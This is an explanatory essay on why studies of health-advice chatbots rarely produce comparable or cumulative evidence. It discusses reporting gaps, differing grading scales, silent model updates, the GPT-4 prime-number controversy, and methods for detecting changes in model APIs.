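# Why evaluations of deployed chatbots fail to accumulate into comparable evidence

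## What a health chatbot study does and what would let studies add up

A chatbot health advice study puts health questions to an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT and scores the answers, usually for accuracy and sometimes also for completeness, safety or readability. The questions may come from patients (what to do about chest pain, for example) or from doctors. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CHART reporting checklist, reports that at least 137 such studies appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. New ones were still coming out in 2026.

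Different readers want different things from these studies. Someone with a sore throat wants to know whether the chatbot on their phone gives safe advice today. In a survey cited by Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024) in *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, 48% of consumers had used generative AI for health concerns. Clinicians have to decide whether to warn patients off chatbots or recommend one, and some consult a chatbot themselves. Regulators need failure rates that hold across products and over time. They may have little other evidence, because software not designed for medical use can fall outside the rules for medical devices, as Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*. Developers need to know which answers failed and whether the next version fixes them.

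### Thirty questions, 80% accurate

In an invented but ordinary study, clinic staff write down 30 questions that patients often ask. One of them types each question into ChatGPT and pastes the answer into a spreadsheet. Two doctors score every answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Both give at least a 4 to 24 of the 30 answers, so the paper reports that ChatGPT was "80% accurate".

That figure depends on five choices: which system the team tested, which questions it asked, how many times it asked each one, who graded the answers and by what standard, and how the team combined the 60 scores into one percentage. If the team had made any of these choices differently, it could have reported a quite different percentage without making a mistake.

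ChatGPT is a chatbot, the product a user talks to. It runs on a model, a trained network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The chatbot adds instructions that users do not see, filters that block some answers, the chat window itself, and often a web search. One chatbot can offer several models or modes. *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, a February 2026 comparison of eight systems, counts GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Think separately, though a clinic could accurately write "ChatGPT" for either.

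Providers also change the system behind a name, sometimes without telling users (a silent change). Some offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that they say will stay fixed. Researchers usually reach a snapshot through an API, an interface that lets software query the model without the chat window. Many health studies use the public website instead. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* queried five chatbots through their public websites in March 2026 and recorded the version names shown on screen, but some platforms showed no more exact identifier.

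A prompt is the text a person gives the chatbot, which in the clinic's case is the patient's question. Thirty prompts stand in for everything patients might ask, so it matters who picked them. For *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, the investigators deliberately chose general questions that they expected chatbots to get right, and 426 of 560 answers (76%) earned the top grade. Yau and colleagues asked four chatbots about ten complaints that bring people to emergency departments, and the share of answers judged "completely accurate" ranged from 70% for headache and overdose to 30% for fainting. Two clinics could therefore test the same chatbot and report very different accuracy just because one asked more about fainting.

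The clinic typed each question once. Each answer to a prompt is a run, and repeating the prompt can produce a different answer because the model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest word, while higher settings let in less likely ones. Chat websites generally hide this setting. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* tested 11 chatbots at default settings, asking each question once per condition, and acknowledged that random variation could not be ruled out. *How appropriate are ChatGPT-5's answers to acne questions?* describes an earlier study in which Ferreira and colleagues collected three answers to each question from separate sessions. If ChatGPT gets a question right two times in three, chance determines whether a single run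 records a success or a failure. With only 30 questions, an 80% score has a wide margin of error in any case.

A grader is the person, or sometimes the model, that scores an answer. The reference standard (also called "ground truth" in CHART) is what the grader compares the answer with. The clinic's doctors relied on their own judgement. Yau and colleagues were more thorough. A trainee physician wrote correct answers from established medical references, and five board-certified specialists graded the chatbots. Even so, agreement among the five was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team also didn't check whether the specialists accepted the trainee's answers as correct, which it lists as a limitation. Some of the marks the chatbots lost may reflect disagreement among doctors.

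The choice of summary number can change the result substantially. If only 15 of the clinic's 30 answers got a 5 from both doctors, counting those alone would make ChatGPT 50% accurate. Yau and colleagues counted only the top score as a success and grouped all lower scores together. But Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, combined eight studies of ChatGPT's answers about keyhole surgery on the hip and counted both 4s and 5s as successes on five-point scales. Neither percentage distinguishes an incomplete answer from one that could hurt somebody. In the emergency study, dangerous advice appeared for all ten complaints, in 5% of responses about a bad cold and 35% of those about a sore throat or back pain.

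### Reproducible, comparable, cumulative

A study is reproducible if the same procedure gives the same result, though usage varies between fields. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" to mean getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" to mean agreement between studies that each collect their own data. The practical question for the clinic is whether a second team following the written procedure would also get 24 out of 30, which involves both.

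Two results are comparable if the difference between them comes from the systems tested and not from how they were tested. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a similar concept in its international vocabulary. Under JCGM's entry for *metrological comparability of measurement results*, results are comparable when they trace back to the same reference. For example, the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre. Health chatbot studies have no such shared reference for "accurate".

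A study can be reproducible without being comparable to any other. Suppose the clinic queries a dated snapshot through the API and publishes its prompts, all the answers and the scoring sheet. A second team repeats the work and also gets 24 of 30. A hospital in the next town tests a rival chatbot just as carefully, but writes its own 30 questions and has pharmacists grade the answers against a national guideline. It gets 18 of 30, which another team confirms. These results don't show whether the rival is worse, because the hospital's questions may have been harder or its pharmacists stricter. Repeating either study would not resolve this. Someone would have to test both chatbots on the same questions with the same graders.

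Something similar has happened with hip surgery. Two of the eight studies that Ramadanov and colleagues combined tested GPT-4o, with surgeons grading the answers on a five-point scale. In one, the surgeons rated 20 of 20 answers accurate. The other tested GPT-4o with and without an added research feature, and the surgeons rated 19 of 30 answers accurate in one set-up and 16 of 30 in the other. The studies used different questions, one had ten graders and the other had two, and OpenAI may have changed the product between the tests. The totals don't show which of these differences mattered.

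Studies are cumulative if together they support a more precise or more general conclusion than any one of them could. Comparability helps but doesn't guarantee this. If five teams put the clinic's 30 questions to the same snapshot and grade the answers in the same way, they confirm one result five times but learn nothing about any other question. If each team instead draws 30 fresh questions from the same large pool, their combined estimate rests on 150 questions and is more precise. The National Academies consider reviewing cumulative evidence often more useful than focusing on whether single studies replicate.

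### What drug trials have that chatbot studies lack

Medicine has a working method for adding studies up. Meta-analysis, or pooling, combines the results of separate studies statistically. In the usual form, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, set out, the pooled result is a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / ΣWᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the effect estimated in trial i and Wᵢ is the trial's weight, commonly 1 divided by the square of its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty). A trial with half the standard error of another then counts four times as much. Pooling improves precision and can let researchers answer questions that no single trial was designed to answer.

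The trials of corticosteroids against COVID-19 show the method working under good conditions. *Corticosteroid therapy for critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Sterne, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) set out the plan for a prospective meta-analysis, in which researchers settle how to combine results before they have them. Seven trials had randomly assigned critically ill patients to a steroid or to usual care or placebo, and the pooled analysis counted deaths within 28 days. Of 678 patients on steroids, 222 died (33%), compared with 425 of the 1,025 on usual care or placebo (41%). *Could Exogenous Insulin Ameliorate the Metabolic Dysfunction Induced by Glucocorticoids and COVID-19?* gives the pooled odds ratio as 0.66, so the odds of dying were about a third lower with steroids. Pooling also allowed a comparison of dexamethasone and hydrocortisone, which had similar estimates. However, the result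 depended on whether the analysis assumed the same true effect in every trial. *Efficacy of COVID-19 Treatments in Intensive Care Unit* cites a version that lets the effect vary between trials, with an odds ratio of 0.70 and a 95% interval of 0.48 to 1.01, which narrowly includes no benefit.

Drug trials do not automatically add up either. In 1992 Lau and colleagues pooled the trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, in order of date. They concluded that the benefit had been statistically significant since 1973, years before two very large trials were run to test it. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, went back to the early trials and judged the pooling invalid because the trials shared a drug but not a comparison or an outcome. Some had compared streptokinase with heparin, others with placebo, glucose or nothing at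 all, and the largest had counted deaths over periods from three weeks to six months. If Boesen and Gluud are right, the two very large trials were worth running.

Chatbot studies don't share a fixed intervention the way trials of the same drug do. Dexamethasone is the same molecule in 2026 as it was in 2020, but the eight hip surgery studies that all tested "ChatGPT" used versions ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.0. Huo and colleagues' review describes the chatbot as the intervention in these studies, yet only one of the 137 papers they examined fully described the version it tested. Testing snapshots would do much to keep the intervention constant, but the more tightly a team controls the system, the less it may resemble the website patients use, with its search and hidden instructions. Researchers often choose the website because they want to see what ordinary users get.

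Outcomes also vary between studies. A death by day 28 means the same in every hospital, but the hip surgery studies graded answers on four different scales. One of these runs from 1 for excellent to 4 for unsatisfactory, while in *Evaluating COPD care assistance*, a study of questions about chronic lung disease, 1 is poor and 3 is good. Cochrane's *Synthesizing the results of included studies*, a set of rules for reviewers, requires them to make sure that higher scores mean the same thing before they combine scales. Reversing a scale is easy, but it is much harder to know whether one team's "good" is equivalent to another team's "minimal clarification needed". Yau and colleagues looked for an accepted standard for grading chatbot advice, found none, and built their own scoring sheet.

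Chatbot studies can also lack a control group, a less obvious problem. A drug trial reports the difference between two groups of patients under the same conditions. If the patients are unusually sick, deaths rise in both groups, and much of the effect on the comparison cancels out. The clinic's 80% has no comparison group, so hard questions and strict graders affect it directly. Studies that test several chatbots with the same questions and graders have something like a control group, and the differences between chatbots might be comparable across studies even where the scores are not. But later teams would have to include at least one of the same systems. Yau and colleagues queried their four chatbots in November 2023 and published eleven months later. By then, two of the four, Google Bard and Bing AI Chat, had been renamed.

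## What published studies report and leave out

A reader would need several details to check the invented clinic's claim of "80% accurate": which version of ChatGPT the staff used and when, what they typed, what it answered, and how the doctors scored the answers. Huo and colleagues checked how many of the early studies of chatbot health advice reported such details. None of the studies described the model fully enough for someone else to repeat the experiment.

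### The first year of papers

The team searched three databases (MEDLINE, Embase and Web of Science) on 27 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Two researchers independently screened the 7,752 records, and a third settled disagreements. After they excluded reviews, opinion pieces and abstracts, 137 studies remained, 135 of which tested ChatGPT. From each paper, the team recorded how the investigators chose and described the chatbot, where the questions came from, how the investigators entered them, and how they judged the answers.

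| Detail | Papers giving it (of 137) |
|---|---|
| Full identification of the model version | 1 |
| Temperature | 2 |
| Date of the queries | 54 |
| Number of queries | 48 |
| Repeat queries to check consistency | 3 |
| Source of the questions | 100 |
| All prompts in full | 93 |
| All answers in full | 65 |
| Number of graders | 97 |
| Blinding of graders | 16 |

Fifty-nine of the papers on ChatGPT gave only a model number, 3.5 or 4. In the other 76, readers can't tell which of those two models produced the answers. A query date would help narrow down the version, but most papers don't give one either.

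The missing answers may be the greater loss, because a chatbot can reply differently the next time and the version that gave the original answers may no longer exist. If a paper includes all of the chatbot's answers, other researchers can still regrade them by a different standard. The remaining 72 papers printed only some of the answers or none.

In 89 papers, the investigators judged the answers by their own opinion and cited no source. Only 21 papers used the recommendations in clinical guidelines, which Huo and colleagues prefer, and 14 gave no basis for the grades.

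These counts describe the literature's first year, before either TRIPOD-LLM or CHART existed, so they can't show how well people report such studies in 2026. They also cover only what investigators wrote down, and some teams may have blinded their graders (hidden from them which system or person wrote each answer) without mentioning it. Huo and colleagues did not rate the quality of the studies because they knew of no validated tool for doing so.

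### Missing information and differing designs

The table mixes two faults that need different remedies. One is missing information. If the clinic's staff know they queried ChatGPT on 3 March but leave the date out of the paper, they could fix the omission by adding one line.

Evaluations are also hard to compare because teams design their studies differently. A paper can fully describe its grading method by saying that two surgeons graded the answers by their own judgement, but a team with two other surgeons still can't apply the same standard.

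Kidney stones provide a good example. Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, reviewed 23 studies, several of which tested chatbots on questions about stones:

- Cil and colleagues put 90 questions written by specialists to GPT-4 and checked the answers against the European urology guidelines. It got 80% of the yes-or-no questions and 93.3% of the open ones right.
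- Altintas and colleagues drew 115 questions from the same guidelines and had a urologist rate how well the answers complied. GPT-4's mean score was 4.80.
- Musheyev and colleagues took common searches from Google Trends and headings from a US health institute's website. They scored four chatbots with DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging patient information, and the median was 4 out of 5.
- Javid and colleagues collected 61 questions from 12 patients and compared ChatGPT's answers with those of practising urologists. ChatGPT did better on accuracy, empathy, completeness and practicality.

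Each team explains what it did clearly enough, but no formula converts 93.3% correct into a mean score of 4.80 or a DISCERN rating, and longer methods sections wouldn't provide one. To make their results comparable, the teams would have had to agree on questions and a scale beforehand, or grade one another's answers afterwards.

Some omissions result from a study's design. For example, a team that uses the ChatGPT website instead of the API usually can't report the temperature.

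### Reviewing 4,609 studies with a model's help

The literature has grown greatly since Huo and colleagues' search. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. The review covered more than health advice. Communicating with and educating patients made up 17% of the tasks, and others included retrieving medical knowledge and simulating assessments.

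Only 1,048 of the studies (23%) used data from real patients. Of those, 19 were prospective randomised trials, the design medicine relies on to test whether a treatment works. Another 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30, so the clinic's sample of 30 questions would not have been unusually small.

Even perfect reporting of an exam-style test would not show how the model would handle a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. The choice of test also affects how models compare with people. Models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 head-to-head comparisons, but the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had. A different mix of comparisons could have produced quite a different percentage.

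Chen and colleagues used language models in their review because reviewing so many studies by hand is hard. Models can do two laborious parts of a review, screening and data extraction. In screening, a model reads a study's title and abstract and decides whether to include it, so it can miss relevant studies or let in irrelevant ones. In data extraction, it reads the paper and fills in a form, recording for example whether the patients were real, so it can put a study in the wrong category.

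How accurately language models extract data from published studies depends on the question. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, published in May 2026, tested four models on extracting 22 items from each of 91 papers. The models matched the experts' answers 88.9–92.9% of the time on simple categories, but only 2.7–15.5% of the time on items that required clinical judgement or information from several sections. The scoring required exact matches, so some of these failures were differences in format, but the most common error was choosing the wrong category.

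Whether a study used real patients, simulated cases or exam questions is probably one of the easier things to extract. If a model got it wrong for one study in ten, it would misclassify about 460 of the 4,609, and some of those errors would cancel out. Even if every error were a missed study of real patients, such studies would still make up only a third of the total.

The count of 19 trials is less reliable. People can read 19 papers and remove any that don't belong, but it is much harder to find a trial that a model has misclassified among the other 4,590. Still, even ten times as many trials would make up only about 4% of the literature, so I trust the finding that trials are rare more than the exact count.

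A model can also repeat the same mistake consistently. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 mini to sort 247 studies under headings such as accuracy, fairness and privacy. An automated check then compared the labels with the type of measurement behind them, and 98.9% matched. This shows that the sorting was consistent, but not that a human expert would agree with it, and the paper lists the lack of an independent human check as a limitation. The sorting rules put "concise" under fairness and inclusiveness, so a study could count towards fairness because it rated whether answers were concise, and the automated check would still record a match.

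Research on how well models perform systematic review tasks also has reporting gaps. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 such studies. They scored how completely the studies reported details of the model, and the average was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 99.8% of the tasks, researchers didn't report locking their test set before refining the prompts. They may therefore have tuned the prompts to the test papers, and accuracy on new papers could be lower.

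Human reviewers also make mistakes. Huo and colleagues' table lists 20 papers with standardised prompts and 119 without, a total of two more than they reviewed.

### Both faults in later studies

Smaller reviews of single specialties give a closer view of the newer studies. Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, searched up to September 2025 and found 31 studies, ranging from 6 invented cases to 4,786 patients. They had planned to pool the results but gave up because the populations, systems and outcomes differed too much. Most teams had asked each question only once. They had also made up their own scales for qualities such as usefulness and appropriateness, so a score in one study had no clear equivalent in another. (The review has slips as well: it counts 19 studies as cross-sectional in one place and 22 in another.)

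Gorenshtein and colleagues also found no blinding in 24 of the 31 studies. They worry that graders who know a chatbot wrote an answer may favour the new technology, though a sceptical doctor might just as easily mark the answer down. Their count doesn't separate teams that left graders unblinded from teams that didn't mention blinding.

*Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes studies that did not blind their graders from studies that did not report whether they had. It reviews 31 studies that compared models' recommendations with guidelines or with the decisions of tumour boards, which are meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Eight teams reported blinding their graders, 14 stated that they had not, and the other nine are in neither group. Clearer reporting would help with those nine, but the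 weakness in the 14 is in the study itself.

Reporting in this field was uneven. Twenty-three of the 31 papers gave the prompts in enough detail to reuse them, but only three fully specified settings such as temperature. Papers elsewhere often omit the exact model version too. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found it in just 68 of 246 radiology papers, with no clear improvement after the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline appeared.

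The study designs varied just as much. In the 11 breast cancer studies, agreement between model and tumour board ranged from 16% to 94%. Konzmann and colleagues attribute this range to newer models, better prompts and differences in rigour. That is plausible, but these factors changed together from study to study, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The studies also defined agreement differently. Only four of the 31 teams systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically serious ones, so in the other studies a small difference in dose could count the same as the wrong treatment.

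In their review, Matsuoka and colleagues found 1,454 distinct types of measurement among the 3,646 results they extracted, or about two and a half results per type on average.

Matsuoka and colleagues also checked whether the better-reported studies gave different results. Keeping only studies that scored at least 3 out of 5 for transparency changed the averages by no more than 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reporting may still matter, because the filter was lenient. Of the 242 studies, 186 passed, and a study could pass without giving a version or date. Two of the five points were for comparing several models and using several measures, which are features of a study's design rather than its reporting. Even if the averages stay the same, poor reporting can leave readers unable to explain why two studies disagree.

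Some recent teams report their work much more carefully. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (September 2026), researchers asked five public chatbots the same 60 English questions about diabetic nerve pain. They started a new conversation for each question, kept the first complete answer, and trained the reviewers to score consistently. They also acknowledged sending each prompt only once and querying the chatbots on different days.

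*A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, by another team and dated October 2026, follows CHART's recommendations and records model identifiers, access routes and testing dates. The team used APIs to ask five models Chinese-language questions about sight loss caused by brain disease. The careful reporting lets readers see that the two studies differ in language, topic and route of access, but readers still can't compare their scores.

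## How the system under test changes while its name stays the same

If a paper gives the model, the access route and the testing dates, readers can identify the system, but they may no longer be able to use it. Suppose the clinic's staff retype their 30 questions into ChatGPT six months later, and the doctors pass 27 answers instead of 24. The name on the screen is the same, but OpenAI may have replaced the model or rewritten its hidden instructions. It may also have changed nothing, in which case the three extra passes come from chance or more lenient grading.

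### New snapshots, silent changes, new products and retirement

Providers often release a new snapshot under an old family name, which then no longer identifies a single system. They usually do this openly, so a careful team can report which snapshot it used. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, put 2,665 questions to two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which they label July and October. The October version scored higher overall (75.2% against 69.7%) but lower on emergency medicine (90.7% against 94.6%) and general medicine (93% against 96%). Its higher total came almost entirely from a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, where accuracy rose from 33% to 50%. Moëll and colleagues consider that set the least reliable of their four.

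A provider can also change a model without announcing it or changing its API name. It might train the model a little further, compress it so that it runs more cheaply, or move it to different hardware. Sometimes the change is accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

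On a chat website, the product around the model can change while the model stays the same. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered hidden instructions on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. If a chatbot searches the web, its answers can also change when the pages it draws on change. A provider may also choose between models automatically, for example by sending some questions to a smaller model at busy times, so two patients could get answers from different models on the same afternoon.

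Finally, providers retire models, and after that nobody can repeat a study that used them. The old name may still work after the model is retired. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company recorded this in its public changelog, but a researcher who didn't read it would have kept getting answers under the old name without knowing they came from a different model.

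### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that results can change while a model's name stays the same. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using the API at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps random variation low. In one task, the models were told to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

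Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but James Zou, one of the three researchers, explained in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to call either model better or worse in general. The researchers chose the two snapshots because OpenAI offered them side by side as different versions. The comparison therefore shows how much two versions called "GPT-4" can differ, not that OpenAI had silently changed a model.

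Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that GPT-4 had lost any ability. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they pointed out that the first version of the paper had used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version checked for divisors, and at best both listed the right steps and then guessed.

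The revised paper of October 2023, which is the source of the 84% and 51% figures, includes 500 composite numbers. Its percentages translate into these counts for GPT-4:

| Correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 488 | 12 |
| 500 composite numbers | 352 | 499 |
| All 1,000 | 840 | 511 |

In June, GPT-4 answered "composite" for 987 of the 1,000 numbers. Anyone could score 50% on this test by answering "composite" every time. The June version looks much better than the earlier one if you count only the composite numbers, and much worse if you count only the primes.

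The March version's answers are harder to dismiss as guesses, since it got 352 of the composite numbers right. But the two teams used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that the last digit wouldn't help. Chen, Zaharia and Zou chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may well have identified the easy ones and guessed at the rest.

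The average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because the June version ignored the request to think step by step and gave only its answer. In March that request had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a model's capability (what it can do) and its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Providers regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that costs far less than building a new model. I find Narayanan and Kapoor's reading of the prime-number results more convincing than the headlines, but as they accept, someone whose prompt has stopped working is hardly better off for knowing that another prompt would work.

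A study of chatbot health advice also measures behaviour, since it scores the answers to particular prompts. But the size of the drop on prime numbers is weak evidence of how much performance on medical questions changed. The same two GPT-4 snapshots scored 86.6% and 82.1% on 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam, a difference of about 15 questions.

### Detecting a silent change from a single letter

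Rerunning a whole set of test questions to find out whether a model has changed is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead compared features of models' writing, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, but still used 2,000 generated fictional reviews per OpenAI model.

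Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed log-probability tracking, which needs only a one-letter prompt and one token of output. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. A log probability of −0.50 corresponds to a probability of about 61%, and −1.20 to about 30%.

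The test compares two periods, or two providers that claim to serve the same model:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat the request several times. The values wobble even if nothing has changed, because the provider processes each request alongside other people's and on varying hardware.
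3. Average each token's log probability over the repeats. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response, since the token's own value can't be higher.
4. Do the same for the other period, and compare the averages.

The comparison produces a single number, S, which is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, and bᵢ is its average in the second. Suppose only two tokens appear, with averages of −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.52 and −1.90 in the second. The differences are 0.02 and 0.70, so S = (0.02 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.36.

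Whether 0.36 is large depends on how much the values vary when the system hasn't changed. The tester can check this with a permutation test, which doesn't assume that the values follow any particular distribution. With ten responses from each period, for example, the tester would pool all 20, split them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculate S. If the system hasn't changed, it shouldn't matter which period a response came from, and many random splits should give an S of 0.36 or more. If only three of 1,000 random splits do, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that the two periods differ.

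To test the method's sensitivity, the team altered five small open models in 290 ways, ranging from heavy damage to a single step of fine-tuning. Given one altered and one unaltered model, S was higher for the altered one about 92% of the time. For a method based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, the figure was 88%. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking every hour for a year would cost $332 with the algebra questions and $0.14 with the letter "x".

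### What the monitoring found

The team then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, so the same model at two providers counts twice. The team compared each run of 24 responses with the next 24 and, instead of using the permutation test, flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The S of 0.36 in the example above would not have been flagged, however small its p-value.

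Even with that strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. This works out at roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where about six would have been expected at the average rate. OpenAI's API models therefore seem to have been steadier than most, at least in terms of large changes.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the imbalance. The seven companies that hosted open-weight models averaged about one change per endpoint per year, while OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together averaged about one per endpoint every four years. One of Azure's two changes was to GPT-4o, which OpenAI also serves, so researchers should record the host as well as the model. A team can avoid a hosting company's changes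 by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers.

These changes are unconfirmed because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

The method has several other limits:

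- Only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.
- A high S could come from a new model or merely from new hardware, and the number doesn't distinguish them.
- A provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it consistently while changing everything else. It could also refuse such short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.
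- A change in the probabilities after the letter "x" doesn't show that any medical answer got better or worse.

The last limit matters most for health studies. A clinic that detected a change halfway through its testing would know to report the two halves separately, but it would have to ask the medical questions again to learn what difference the change made.

The same group's 2026 method, B3IT, doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, so a tiny change in the model can break the tie. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps the ones that don't always produce the same token. Suppose one of these prompts produces "A" 27 times and "B" 23 times in 50 tries. If it later produces only "A", and several other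 prompts also now produce only one token each, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found usable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five prompts for each, and identified eight lasting changes. The changelog confirmed only one of these, Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, but this is still better evidence than the earlier monitoring produced, since no provider confirmed any change then. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token.

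Both methods need an API because chat websites don't provide log probabilities and generally don't let users set the temperature to zero. So neither can monitor the version of ChatGPT that most patients use.

### Asking the same medical questions again

Researchers can test the website for changes by asking the same questions on two dates and comparing the answers. Several medical teams have done this, but most asked each question only once per date. Their results are hard to interpret because a chatbot's answers vary between runs even if nothing has changed. If a chatbot picks one of two options 80% of the time and the other 20%, two runs will disagree 32% of the time.

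Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues report the largest improvement in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (2026). They put 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam to ChatGPT in June 2023 and again in December 2024, selecting "GPT-4" in the menu both times. Correct answers rose from 168 (88.0%) to 179 (93.7%) when the questions included the multiple-choice options, and from 130 (68.1%) to 156 (81.7%) when they did not.

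The paper compares the two rounds with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed and checks whether the changes lean in one direction. For the multiple-choice questions, the p-value was 0.027, which is consistent with about 16 questions changing from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. For the free-text answers, the paper reports a p-value of 1.00, meaning no sign of a difference, but this can't be right. The second round had 26 more correct answers, so the p-value couldn't be much above 0.01 even if as many answers as possible had changed in both directions. This larger improvement is therefore statistically significant too.

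It is still unclear what improved. Baskaran and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's updates strengthened GPT-4's clinical reasoning, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a new model from other explanations. Web browsing was switched on in both rounds and the practice papers are online with worked answers, so ChatGPT may have become better at finding them. The answers were graded by one doctor, with a senior colleague checking doubtful ones, and if the doctor graded the two rounds 18 months apart, the standard for free-text answers could have shifted. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result because marking those answers requires little judgement.

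A comparison of one chatbot over time can involve two different models, even when the change is disclosed. Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, gave 12 patient scenarios to three chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Google's Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Microsoft's Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. But Gemini ran on Gemini 1.0 Pro the first time and Gemini 2.5 Pro the second, so its seven changes are differences between two models with the same product name.

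The paper names one model each for ChatGPT and Copilot. Four changed answers out of 12 is about what an unchanged chatbot would produce if it chose one of two options 80% of the time in every scenario. The researchers had also picked scenarios in which specialists themselves disagree, and chatbots may answer those less consistently. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT's advice improved. Effraimidis and colleagues report that its answers matched the guidelines in eight scenarios at first and ten later, a gain of two, but also that three answers moved towards the guidelines and two moved away, which would be a net gain of one.

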